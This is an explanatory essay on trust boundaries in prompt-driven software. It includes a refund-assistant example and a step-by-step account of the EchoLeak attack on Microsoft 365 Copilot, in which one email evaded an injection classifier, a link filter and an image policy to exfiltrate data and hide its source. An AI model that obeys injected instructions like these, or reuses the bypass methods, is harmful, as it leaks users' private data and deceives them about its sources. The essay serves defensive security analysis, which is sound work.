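# Trust boundaries in software driven by natural-language prompts

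## What a trust boundary is, and what changes when a prompt steers the program

A trust boundary is a place in a computer system where data or commands pass between parties or components with different rights or trustworthiness. The system has to check what crosses it. For example, a web server checks the text that a stranger types into a form, and an operating system checks a program that asks for administrator rights. In ordinary software, a programmer can point to the line of code where the check happens. A growing amount of software leaves some of its decisions to a language model, which takes in instructions, documents and data as one text. In such software, that line of code can be hard to find and sometimes does not exist.

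Much of the vocabulary comes from the shared computers of the 1970s. A principal is a person, organisation or program on whose authority a system does something, such as a customer who has logged in to an online bank. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), used an airline to show why principals need different rights. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might keep the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

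The same paper sets out least privilege, the rule that every program and every user should work with only the rights the job requires. For instance, a program that draws sales charts should be able to read the sales table but not change it. The paper also sets out complete mediation, the rule that every access to every object must pass an authority check. The enforcement point is the component that allows or refuses the action.

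The trusted computing base (TCB) consists of the parts of a system whose failure would break its security. A phone's TCB includes the core of the operating system but not a game, because a bug in the game should not expose the owner's messages. "Trusted" means that users depend on the TCB, whether or not it deserves their trust, so engineers try to keep it small enough to inspect.

A confused deputy is a program misled into using its own permissions for the person who misled it, who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because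 the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the request, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy did not blame the code that wrote the output, which was correct when its programmers wrote it. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and its own licence, and it had no way to specify which one it was using for a given request. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that designates a file and grants access to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

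### An explicit boundary: the SQL example

SQL is the language in which most programs put questions to a database. Suppose an online shop looks up a customer's orders by joining pieces of text:

```
query = "SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

A visitor who types `tom` gets Tom's orders. A visitor who types `tom' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early, and the rest of his text becomes part of the command:

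```
SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = 'tom' OR '1'='1'
```

Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the database returns everyone's orders. This is SQL injection. The programmer thought of `name` as a value, but the database received a single string with nothing to mark where the programmer's part ended.

The standard repair, and the one that OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists first (OWASP is a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security), is the parameterised query:

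```
query = prepare("SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = ?")
query.run(name)
```

The database parses the command before it receives the value of `name`, so the command's structure is already fixed and the question mark can only be filled by a value. Given the hostile input, the database searches for a customer whose full name is `tom' OR '1'='1` and finds none. The question mark now marks the boundary in the code, where a reviewer can see it, and a simple tool can search a million lines for queries that lack it.

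A placeholder in a parameterised query can stand only for a value, so where a user's choice affects a table name or a sort order, OWASP advises picking from a fixed list in the code. Placeholders also don't determine whether a visitor may see Tom's orders. An attacker can enter a well-formed name that belongs to someone else, and the application will fetch the record because it has access to the whole table. This is the same problem as Hardy's compiler, and fixing it requires an ownership check and a database account with narrower rights.

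### How a model call is assembled

A prompt-driven system is software whose behavior depends partly on how a language model interprets natural-language text, not only on fixed code. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, each identified by a number. It computes how likely each possible token is to come next in a sequence, the surrounding software picks one, and the process repeats. All the text the model receives in one call is its context.

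OpenAI documents how a context is assembled for its open gpt-oss models in unusual detail, using a question about the weather as an example. The text begins with general settings, such as the date, followed by the developer's standing instructions (usually called the system prompt), definitions of the available tools with plain-English notes on what each one does, and the user's question. The model then adds a line of reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request to the weather function that includes the city's name. The surrounding software stops generating when it reaches a marker at the end of the request. Ordinary code runs the function, appends the result to the text as another message, and sends the whole text back into the model. An agent is a model that works in this loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. Documents also enter the context through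 these steps, when the application pastes them into the request or a tool fetches them.

Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that its API builds a single system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and any system prompt the developer supplied. The separate speech bubbles of a chat window exist only on the screen, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". According to Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens*, the software joins all the messages into one prompt, which the model processes in full on every call because it retains nothing between calls.

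The sequence does contain labels. Reserved tokens mark where a message begins and which role it belongs to, and a carefully written application can prevent a customer's text from ever producing one of those reserved tokens. So the labels can be accurate. What the model lacks is any step that treats the labelled text differently, in the way that a database treats a bound value differently from a command. A parameterised query has the form

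```
run(parse(command), value)
```

with two inputs that take separate routes. If `s` stands for the system prompt, `u` for the user's request, `d` for documents and `r` for tool results, a model call has the form

```
P(next token | s + u + d + r)
```

where the plus sign means joining end to end. There is one input, and the same arithmetic carries the influence of every token in it, whoever wrote them. OpenAI lists an order of precedence for conflicts, with the system message at the top and tool results at the bottom, but that order is a habit the model acquired in training. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label.

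### A refund assistant, written twice

Take a small shop that wants software to handle refund requests. The software should read customers' emails, look up their orders and refund up to 50 pounds without a member of staff. In ordinary code it might look like this:

```
def handle(email):
    customer = accounts.require(email.verified_sender)     # 1
    number = find_order_number(email.body)                 # 2
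    order = db.run("SELECT * FROM orders "
                   "WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?",
                   number, customer.id)                    # 3
    if order is None or order.refunded or not order.returned:
        return pass_to_staff(email)
    if order.price > 50:                                   # 4
        return pass_to_staff(email)
    payments.refund(order.id, order.price)
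```

This program is safe and rather stupid. It finds a six-digit number in the email and ignores everything else, so a customer who writes that the blue mug came cracked and a neighbour signed for it has to wait for a person. A language model can deal with such an email, and the shop might replace the whole function with a system prompt:

```
You handle refunds for an online shop. Read the customer's email
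and look up the order with get_order. If the customer is entitled
to a refund, call issue_refund. Refund no more than 50 pounds.
Deal only with orders that belong to the person who wrote the email.
```

It comes with two tools. `get_order` takes an order number and returns the record. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, and pays the refund using the shop's key to the payment service. The numbered lines of the code have counterparts in the new version, though most are now sentences.

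| Boundary | In the code | In the prompt version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is writing | Line 1 matches the address that the mail server verified with an account | The sender's address is a line of text in the context |
| Email text and commands | Line 2 keeps six digits and drops the rest | The entire email enters the context |
| Whose order it is | Line 3 can return only this customer's orders | One sentence of the prompt; `get_order` returns any order |
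| The 50-pound limit | Line 4 compares two numbers | One sentence of the prompt; `issue_refund` accepts any sum |

An email might contain a paragraph that imitates a note from the shop's management and announces a higher limit. In the code version the paragraph has no effect, because nothing reads it. In the prompt version it is in the same token sequence as the sentence about 50 pounds, and the refund depends on how the model interprets the two together. If the model settles on £400, `issue_refund` pays £400, because the tool holds the key and has no rule of its own. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

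Such an email is a prompt injection, in which untrusted content changes what the model does. Content is untrusted if someone without authority over the system could have written or altered it. The injection is indirect when it arrives in material that the model reads for someone else, as when it reads the customer's email for the shop. It would also be indirect if a courier had typed the text into a delivery note in the order record, and in that case the customer might be innocent. If the shop put the same assistant behind a chat window and a visitor typed the false note there, the injection would be direct. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, makes the same distinction between crafted input to the model and instructions inside web pages, emails or files that the agent retrieves.

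A prompt can cause trouble even when nobody attacks it. "No more than 50 pounds" could mean per order, per email or per day. The code resolves this by allowing one refund per order. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, argues that a model's interpretation should not serve as authorisation, partly because of such ambiguity and partly because a model may behave differently on repeated runs.

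Researchers disagree about whether the model belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places it outside, like any program that an operating system runs but does not trust. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights and the system prompt in the TCB, but also calls the model an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation. Much of the disagreement depends on whether one is describing a system or designing one. In the prompt version of the refund assistant, the limit holds only if the model applies it, so the model is part of the TCB whatever the shop intended. Relying on the model to enforce the limit is weak protection. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of improper requests leaves the remaining 1% for attackers to exploit.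 They compare it to memory protection that works only some of the time.

The shop can keep the prompt and take the model out of the TCB by moving the checks into ordinary code. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for systems in which agents delegate work to one another, treats natural-language instructions of any origin as data and never as authorisation. Authority comes only from a signed session record that the infrastructure holds. For the refund assistant, the mail gateway would open a session that records the verified customer and the refund limit, and `issue_refund` would compare every request with that record before paying. These checks would be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same answer, whatever the model concluded. If an email persuaded the model to request £400, `issue_refund` would refuse. The model would still judge the merits of each claim, so an email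 that convinced it that an intact kettle arrived broken could still get its writer up to £50.

A refund desk is a fairly easy case because the shop can set the assistant's permissions before the first email arrives. Christodorescu and colleagues give a harder one. A user of GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the job is finished. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but could not access the rest of the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. By then the context may contain text from strangers, so software that uses the context to work out the new permissions may be relying on untrusted text.

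An agent shouldn't refuse every instruction it finds while working, either. It may discover that issue 745 depends on another issue and sensibly read both, and a tool's documentation is useful only because it changes what the model does. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a harmful injection from a welcome adjustment by where the text came from and how much it changed. Current agents have trouble telling where an instruction came from once it is in the context.

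### The NCSC's argument

On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article warns against treating prompt injection as a form of SQL injection. Many engineers do this when they first encounter prompt injection, and they look for an equivalent of the question-mark placeholder in parameterised SQL queries.

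He first grants that prompt injection resembles SQL injection. Suppose a recruiter's system instructs a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. Data has become an instruction, as it does in SQL injection. But he argues that the two differ in kind in a database, because the engine carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in a query. Parameterised queries work because they enforce this existing difference. He finds no such difference inside a language model, where there is "only ever 'next token'". Filters that look for attacks, training that favours the developer's instructions and markers around untrusted text are all attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

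He therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, as Hardy did with capabilities. In his view, they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and limit the harm it causes, and a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Suppliers' own documentation shows that the model receives the prompt as a single sequence of tokens. Current models enforce no security boundary within that sequence, because nothing in the computation prevents a token with a low-ranking label from determining the output. In contrast, parameterised queries stop SQL injection wherever the query syntax allows a placeholder.

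"Inherently confusable" is a judgement that David C presents as his own argument. His statement that prompt injection may never go away is a forecast based on how present models work, and someone might yet build a model that takes commands and data through separate inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* shares his expectation, conjecturing that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. Attackers repeatedly broke such defences in image-recognition models, and the same has happened with language models. That history is good reason to plan for failure, but it is not proof, and the paper lists as an open question whether anyone can build a practical model that provably keeps the two apart. It adds that even such a model would not solve the whole problem, because false data containing no instructions can still end up in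 the arguments of a tool call.

David C's second forecast is a fear that breaches will surge as companies build language models into most of their applications, as they did with SQL injection. That attack became known in the 1990s and, by his account, peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few of those sites had protected themselves. A decade of compromises and leaks led to better defaults. The comparison may even be too hopeful. SQL injection attacks could decline because a complete fix existed and developers only had to adopt it. If his first forecast is right, prompt injection has no such fix.

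His practical advice is sound whether or not the forecasts prove right. He says that, at worst, a prompt injection lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the model's tools, and he wants safeguards outside the model to constrain the system's actions. He also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

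Applied strictly, the rule rules out the refund assistant, because customers cannot issue refunds to themselves and a model that reads their emails should therefore not have `issue_refund` at all. A shop that wants the assistant anyway has to accept that anyone with an unrefunded order may obtain up to £50 by writing a persuasive email. If `issue_refund` enforces the £50 limit and pays only once per order, the shop's maximum loss is the total value of its unrefunded orders, counting each at no more than £50. If the limit exists only in the prompt, the maximum loss is whatever the payment account will pay out.

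## EchoLeak: what a conventional threat model of a mail assistant shows and misses

The refund assistant was risky because it could pay out money. An assistant that only reads and answers questions can also be risky, though it looks safer. Microsoft 365 Copilot worked much like this in early 2025. It answered employees' questions about their company's mail and documents, and it could not send an email on its own. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a stranger could extract company data from it by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

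### How one email got data out

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model answers, ordinary software searches for relevant material and pastes what it finds into the context. The search covered the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to the discoverers' account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Only signed-in employees could ask Copilot a question, but anyone who knew an employee's email address could put text in the mailbox that Copilot searched.

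The attacker first had to get the email into the search results. Search systems of this kind usually cut documents into chunks and fetch the chunks whose meaning is closest to the question. A short email about one subject would rarely come up, so the researchers sent a long one, written as a series of guides to personnel matters such as leave and onboarding, with the same instructions repeated in each. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, but in the researchers' test Copilot fetched the email for questions on various topics.

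The instructions told the model to pick the most sensitive item in its context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Any request for that address would send the data to the attacker, because a server records the addresses visitors request. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public material, without running it, and explains how it got past each safeguard.

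Microsoft had a separate classifier trained to spot injected instructions in incoming text. The researchers worded their instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Companies routinely send such requests, and the classifier let this one through.

Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers. Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format text, lets an author put a link's address beside the words or further down, like a footnote. The filter recognised only the first form. A user still had to click a footnote-style link, so the researchers had the model write a footnote-style image instead, which a browser loads automatically.

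Copilot's content security policy, which lists the hosts from which the browser may load images, did not include the attacker's server. It did include Microsoft's own domains, and one of them ran a Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser therefore sent its request to Teams, which passed the data on to the attacker. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint in the same way, but the employee first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

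Copilot normally named the documents it used for an answer. The email contained an instruction not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. At most, the employee would have noticed a broken image in the answer. According to Ravia, an attacker could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and every document Copilot had fetched for the conversation.

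The link filter and the image rule show that deterministic checks in ordinary code can still be wrong. Both worked as programmed but had familiar flaws. The filter's list of link notations was incomplete, and the image rule trusted a host that would relay requests for anyone.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished repairing it on its own servers in May. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the notice of 11 June, in which Microsoft told customers that it had fully mitigated the flaw, that they did not need to act and that nobody had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from outside content, and that companies can restrict its use of outside messages in some contexts. According to Ravia, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack before the repair.

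*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of this kind in Copilot, from February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link as invisible characters. The attack worked only if the victim clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. It has since disclosed further flaws that leaked information from Copilot, in October 2025 and in 2026 (Microsoft, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*).

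*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, although both agreed that an attacker needed no account and no action by the victim. The scoring system has a field called scope, which records whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system meant to contain it. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) marks the scope as changed for the October 2025 flaw, which also scored 9.3. An equally easy attack that only discloses data scores 7.5 when the scope is unchanged. Microsoft and the database may therefore have disagreed about whether EchoLeak crossed a trust boundary.

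### The assistant as a data flow diagram

Security engineers usually look for such crossings with a threat model, a structured search for what could go wrong in a design. Many begin with a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists the diagram's four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores and the flows between them. The analyst then marks the trust boundaries that the flows cross.

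In a diagram of Copilot, the external entities are the employee, the outside sender and the sender's web server. The mailbox and the company's files are data stores. The processes are the search, the model, the page that displays the answer and the Teams service. An email flows from the sender into the mailbox, crossing the company's outer boundary, where a spam filter inspects it. A question flows from the employee to the search, crossing a boundary at the sign-in. The search reads the mailbox and files with the employee's rights and passes the question and what it finds to the model. The answer flows to the page. If the answer contains an image, a request flows from the browser through Teams to the sender's web server, crossing the outer boundary outward.

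An analyst can easily draw this diagram in a way that hides the attack. After delivery, the stranger's email sits in an internal store beside messages from colleagues. If the analyst puts the mailbox and the model in the same trusted zone, the diagram will show no boundary between them. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare assistant, divides its system into eight zones and assumes that flows inside a zone are secure because the parts trust each other. This common simplification works when a zone contains only what its owners put there, which is not true of a mailbox because outsiders can send email to it.

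GTKlondike's *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, published by the AI Village, a community of security researchers and data scientists, avoids this mistake by counting email bodies and web pages as external sources. In its diagram, three boundaries separate the language model from users and outside text, from the functions it can call, and from private data. The boundary with users applies in both directions, because an attacker who steers the model's output can use it against the person reading it. GTKlondike assumes that the surrounding application has no traditional flaws and that nothing filters what passes between the model and its functions or data.

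The next step is to go through STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat. GTKlondike takes each boundary in turn and lists strengths and weaknesses under every heading, leaving out denial of service. Applied to the mail assistant, the full checklist gives this:

| Threat | What it means | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using someone else's identity | The attacker had no need to; an email from any address would do |
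| Tampering | Changing data without permission | The email altered no stored record, but it altered the model's context |
| Repudiation | Acting without leaving a trace | The answer did not name the email that had shaped it |
| Information disclosure | Reading data without permission | An image request carried company data to an outside server |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | A sender could fill the search results with junk, though EchoLeak did not |
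| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one lacks | An outsider got the benefit of the employee's right to read |

Four of the seven vulnerabilities in GTKlondike's analysis describe parts of EchoLeak: prompt injection, output that outsiders can control, a model that cannot withhold what it has read, and access to sensitive data. The warning about output used to attack the reader would have led an analyst to the image in Copilot's answer. *ASTRIDE* (2025), a tool that examines diagrams automatically, extends STRIDE with threats specific to AI, on the view that traditional frameworks do not capture prompt injection effectively. But the table suggests that STRIDE's original categories can cover the attack if the analyst treats the context as something an outsider can tamper with.

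Analysts can also make the old headings more precise. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent programs' source code, splits tampering into two categories according to which component handles the attacker's data. One covers the prompt builder, which assembles the context, and the other covers the tool dispatcher, which carries out the model's requests. This gives reviewers two specific places in the code to inspect.

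The method is less useful for finding remedies. GTKlondike advises treating the model like an ordinary user and checking its permissions at the data source. Copilot already worked that way, since it could read only what the employee could read. Somebody had permitted every flow in the diagram. Strangers may send email, employees may search their own files, Copilot may show them an answer, and the page may load an image from a Microsoft domain. The leak required all four in sequence, but STRIDE is applied to one element or boundary at a time.

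Copilot's credentials did not reveal the problem either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. The diagram does not show this for Copilot, because the model is a single box and an answer shaped by a stranger's email leaves it by the same arrow as one shaped by the employee's question.

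### What taint analysis, review and testing can establish

Engineers can trace untrusted data through ordinary code with static taint analysis, which marks the data as tainted and follows it through the program text without running the program. The analysis raises an alarm if the data can reach a sensitive operation, called a sink. In the online shop, it would follow a visitor's text from the web form to the database command.

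To follow data through a function, the analysis needs a summary of which inputs can affect the result. The summary may include flows that never happen, but it must not omit any that can. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) speeds up writing these summaries by using a language model to generate a candidate, which an ordinary program then checks against the function's code.

Reduced to four lines, the mail assistant looks like this:

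```
found  = search(mailbox, files, question)
prompt = RULES + question + join(found)
answer = model(prompt)
display(remove_links(answer))
```

An analysis can follow the stranger's email as far as the third line. There is no program text behind `model`, so the analysis can't derive a summary of what it does or check a guessed one. If the analysis assumes that nothing in the prompt affects the answer, it misses EchoLeak. If it assumes that everything in the prompt does, it raises an alarm about the email, but it raises the same alarm about an assistant whose model ignores the email.

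Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* that the established tools CodeQL and Semgrep never treat a model's answer as tainted, so they miss every data flow that passes through the model. They built an alternative called PRISM, which uses language models to compare each input with the output and assign one of 25 labels, ranging from verbatim copying of the input to no visible trace of it. The labels also distinguish prose from structured data and from text that a machine will execute, because a shell command that is harmless in a sentence is dangerous in a tool call.

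The team developed the labels on 8,119 pairs of inputs and outputs from public Python programs. They scored taint analysis by F1, which falls with both missed flows and false alarms. A baseline that assumes everything flows scored 47.5%, the best competing method 62.8% and PRISM 81.7%. PRISM also found all six known vulnerabilities the team tested in OpenClaw, a personal assistant, and raised no alarms on the repaired versions.

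These labels describe what a model did with plausible values that the researchers' software supplied, and an attacker would supply different ones. If Copilot usually turns an email into a two-line summary, PRISM can label that use correctly, but the label does not prevent an attacker from using the next email to choose which file Copilot puts in an image address.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, look inside the model instead. Most language models are transformers, in which information moves from one token to a later one only through attention. Each attention head, a small unit inside the network, gives every earlier position a weight and takes a weighted average of what it finds there. Let `a(t,s)` be the weight that position `t` gives to an earlier position `s`. The team proved that a small change at `s` alters the head's output at `t` by at most

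```
a(t,s) × c(t,s) × (size of the change)
```

where `c(t,s)` depends on the head's parameters and on the text. If the weight were zero, the change could not pass through that head. This resembles taint moving along the connections in a program, with attention as the connections.

Attention gives every input at least a little weight. The team also proved that an input with a faint weight can determine the output, and that a head can give an input heavy weight without using it. The weights therefore cannot be used to prove that a particular email had no influence. Sightline, the team's tool, learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. It then sets its threshold to miss only a chosen share of true flows.

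With that share set at about 1%, Sightline removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the false flows on four open models and took at most 0.2 seconds per call. In the same test, which used programs from 2,103 groups of related repositories, only 12 to 14% of inputs did not reach the output, so the crude assumption that everything flows is right for most inputs.

The 1% figure is an average that holds when new calls resemble those used to set the threshold. An email written specifically to evade Sightline breaks that condition. In the team's own test on an agent, no attack got past a policy that blocked consequential tool calls influenced by untrusted text. The result is encouraging, but it does not guarantee the 1% figure against an attacker who studies Sightline first.

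Even with a perfect summary, taint analysis could not distinguish permitted influence from forbidden influence, because it can establish that one piece of text affected another but not what the effect was. When an employee asks what a supplier's email says, the email should influence the answer. Taint analysis would correctly report that influence, but it would report the same thing if the email had told the model which file to leak.

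Code review works better on the code around the model than on the model's instructions. A reviewer who knew Markdown well could have noticed that `remove_links` missed a notation, and one who tried out the allowed hosts could have found the Teams service. But a reviewer reading `RULES` can judge only whether the instructions are sensible, not whether the model will follow them when an email contains conflicting instructions.

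Testing can answer that only for the emails somebody thought to try. In his blog series *Prompt injection*, Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term, describes a study that measured how little such tests prove (Willison, 2025). In *The Attacker Moves Second*, fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, comparing fixed attack texts with attacks that adapted over many attempts.

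Four of the defences were filters that do the same job as Copilot's classifier. Fixed texts achieved the attacker's aim in 0 to 26% of attempts, depending on the filter, while automated adaptive attacks did so in 71 to 94%. In a contest with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, people defeated every defence. A developer who had tested one of these filters with a fixed collection of emails could have seen no attack succeed and concluded that the filter worked.

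### Rules that limit what the assistant can combine

Nobody can establish in advance which text will steer the answer, so several people have proposed rules for the rest of the system. The best known is from Willison (2025), who advises users in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data from any agent that has all three. He does not accept filters as a substitute, even ones that catch 95% of attacks.

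For Copilot, the first two are obvious, since the employee's files are private and strangers write to the mailbox. The third is easy to overlook in a list of tools, because Copilot had no tool for sending mail. Data could instead leave when the browser loaded an image. Willison counts image requests and clickable links as ways to communicate, and he notes that suppliers usually fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves.

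Finding every way data can leave a system can be difficult, as a related attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT showed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature collect data from a connected Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company could have locked down its employees' browsers and still have seen no sign of the theft in its own records. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

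Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule and broadens it to include harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: (A) process untrustworthy inputs, (B) access sensitive systems or private data, and (C) change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent must have human supervision or some other reliable check.

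Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot. Without A, the bot reads messages only from trustworthy senders. Without B, it works in something like a test environment, with no real inbox. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it is sent. An agent may also change configuration partway through. For instance, it could search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems.

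Copilot would have satisfied Meta's rule on paper. It read strangers' mail and private files, but it could not send messages, and the link filter and the image rule were meant to keep its answers from contacting outside servers. Its designers had in effect chosen to do without property C, but the two checks failed to enforce that choice. Meta writes that following its rule reduces the severity of risks deterministically. That is true only if ordinary code removes the excluded property from the whole system, including the software that displays the answer.

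Removing A, by keeping outside mail out of Copilot's context, would have stopped EchoLeak earlier. Reddy and Gujral write that the attack "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. Yet in their table of defences, which they call theoretical, they mark an internal-only default as failing to stop the automatic leak. They are right that the attack fails as long as the exclusion holds, because the model cannot follow an email it never receives. A default is weaker, since an employee who asks Copilot to include outside mail brings the attacker's text back into the context.

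David C repeats a rule of thumb that leads to a different design, in which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. Once a stranger's email is in the context, Copilot should lose access to the company's files, because the stranger has no right to read them. Ravia calls what went wrong an "LLM scope violation", a breach of much the same principle, since an email from outside the company should not be able to direct the model to data from inside it.

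Copilot's search put the email and the files into the context together, so removing tools afterwards would have been too late. The software would have to check who wrote each search result before any of them reach the model. Reddy and Gujral suggest sorting sources into tiers of trust and drawing each answer from one tier. Checking the sender's address would not be enough, because it would let the stranger's words through if a colleague forwarded the email.

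Suppose an employee asks whether a supplier's offer fits the department's budget. To answer, the assistant needs an outsider's email and an internal spreadsheet in the same context. The privilege rule forbids this, but the trifecta and the Rule of Two both permit it if nothing in the answer can contact the outside world. Many useful questions to a mail assistant need this combination, so companies will probably prefer to block outbound channels, even though EchoLeak showed how easily one can remain open.

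### When two properties are enough

Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because the trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things can do harm without access to anything private.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may write and communicate only where nothing important to its user is at stake, such as in a sandbox. Meta changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

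The reply preserves the rule by making B very broad. Consider a mail assistant that reads strangers' messages and can delete mail but cannot send anything out. It falls outside the trifecta because no data can leave. Under Ayzenberg's reading, the mailbox is a sensitive system, so the assistant has all three of the rule's properties and needs supervision. That seems right, since an injected email could make it delete a contract. But the designer has to decide which systems are sensitive, and the count of three depends on that judgement.

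Combining untrustworthy inputs with private data creates a problem that Ayzenberg's definition does not address. A stranger might write that a supplier has changed its bank account. An employee then asks the assistant where to send a payment, and the answer gives the stranger's account number. The employee makes the transfer, without the assistant sending or changing anything. Meta's rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answer, which Meta places among the less serious results of prompt injection, but in an accounts department it could be among the most expensive. Drawing each answer from a single tier of trust would help, because the page could then label this answer as coming entirely from outside mail.

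Supervision also has limits. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that some agents run in the background, where stopping for approval is impractical. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar observes that the agents companies already use often have the whole trifecta, and concentrates on reducing the damage an attack can do. For a mail assistant, that damage depends largely on what the software searches. If it searches only the staff handbook to answer a question about parental leave, an injected instruction to find the most sensitive item in the context can expose little.

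## Secrets and access rules written into a system prompt

Ordinary code restricted Copilot to files its user could open, but some applications leave access control to the system prompt. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* describes a bank's chatbot whose prompt sets a $5,000 daily transaction limit, and another prompt that tells the model to refuse requests about other users. Developers also put passwords and API keys in system prompts. An API key is a string that a program presents to use a service, so anyone who copies it can use the service too.

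Putting a limit in the system prompt is appealing because the developer is already describing the assistant's job there and needs to add only one sentence. A check in code means changing the payment function. *Agentic security*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, points out that people using low-code tools now build agents too, and they may have no access to that function. The model also needs some of the information, since it cannot tell a customer about a limit it hasn't been given. And a limit in the prompt usually works in testing, because most testers ask for ordinary refunds.

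System prompt leakage is the disclosure of the prompt, or of something in it, to someone who should not see it. OWASP treats the leak as a symptom of an earlier mistake, such as storing a password in the prompt or relying on the model alone to enforce a transaction limit. Hiding the prompt's wording would not help much, because an attacker can work out most of the rules by sending requests and seeing which ones the model refuses. OWASP's 2026 list calls the risk "hidden context exposure". According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new name covers any part of the context that the application hides from users but an attacker can read back.

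### The Nevan study

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested how well models keep a secret written into their system prompt. Their project, Nevan, is a capture-the-flag game, a format from security contests in which an attacker proves a break-in by producing a hidden string. Every model received the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code of letters and digits. The prompt ordered the model never to reveal the code, including through translation, poetry, riddles or games.

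An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a researcher then tried to extract the code. An attempt succeeded if the exact 16-character code appeared in a reply. Software deleted the code from each reply before the agent saw it, so the agent learned only whether the attempt had worked.

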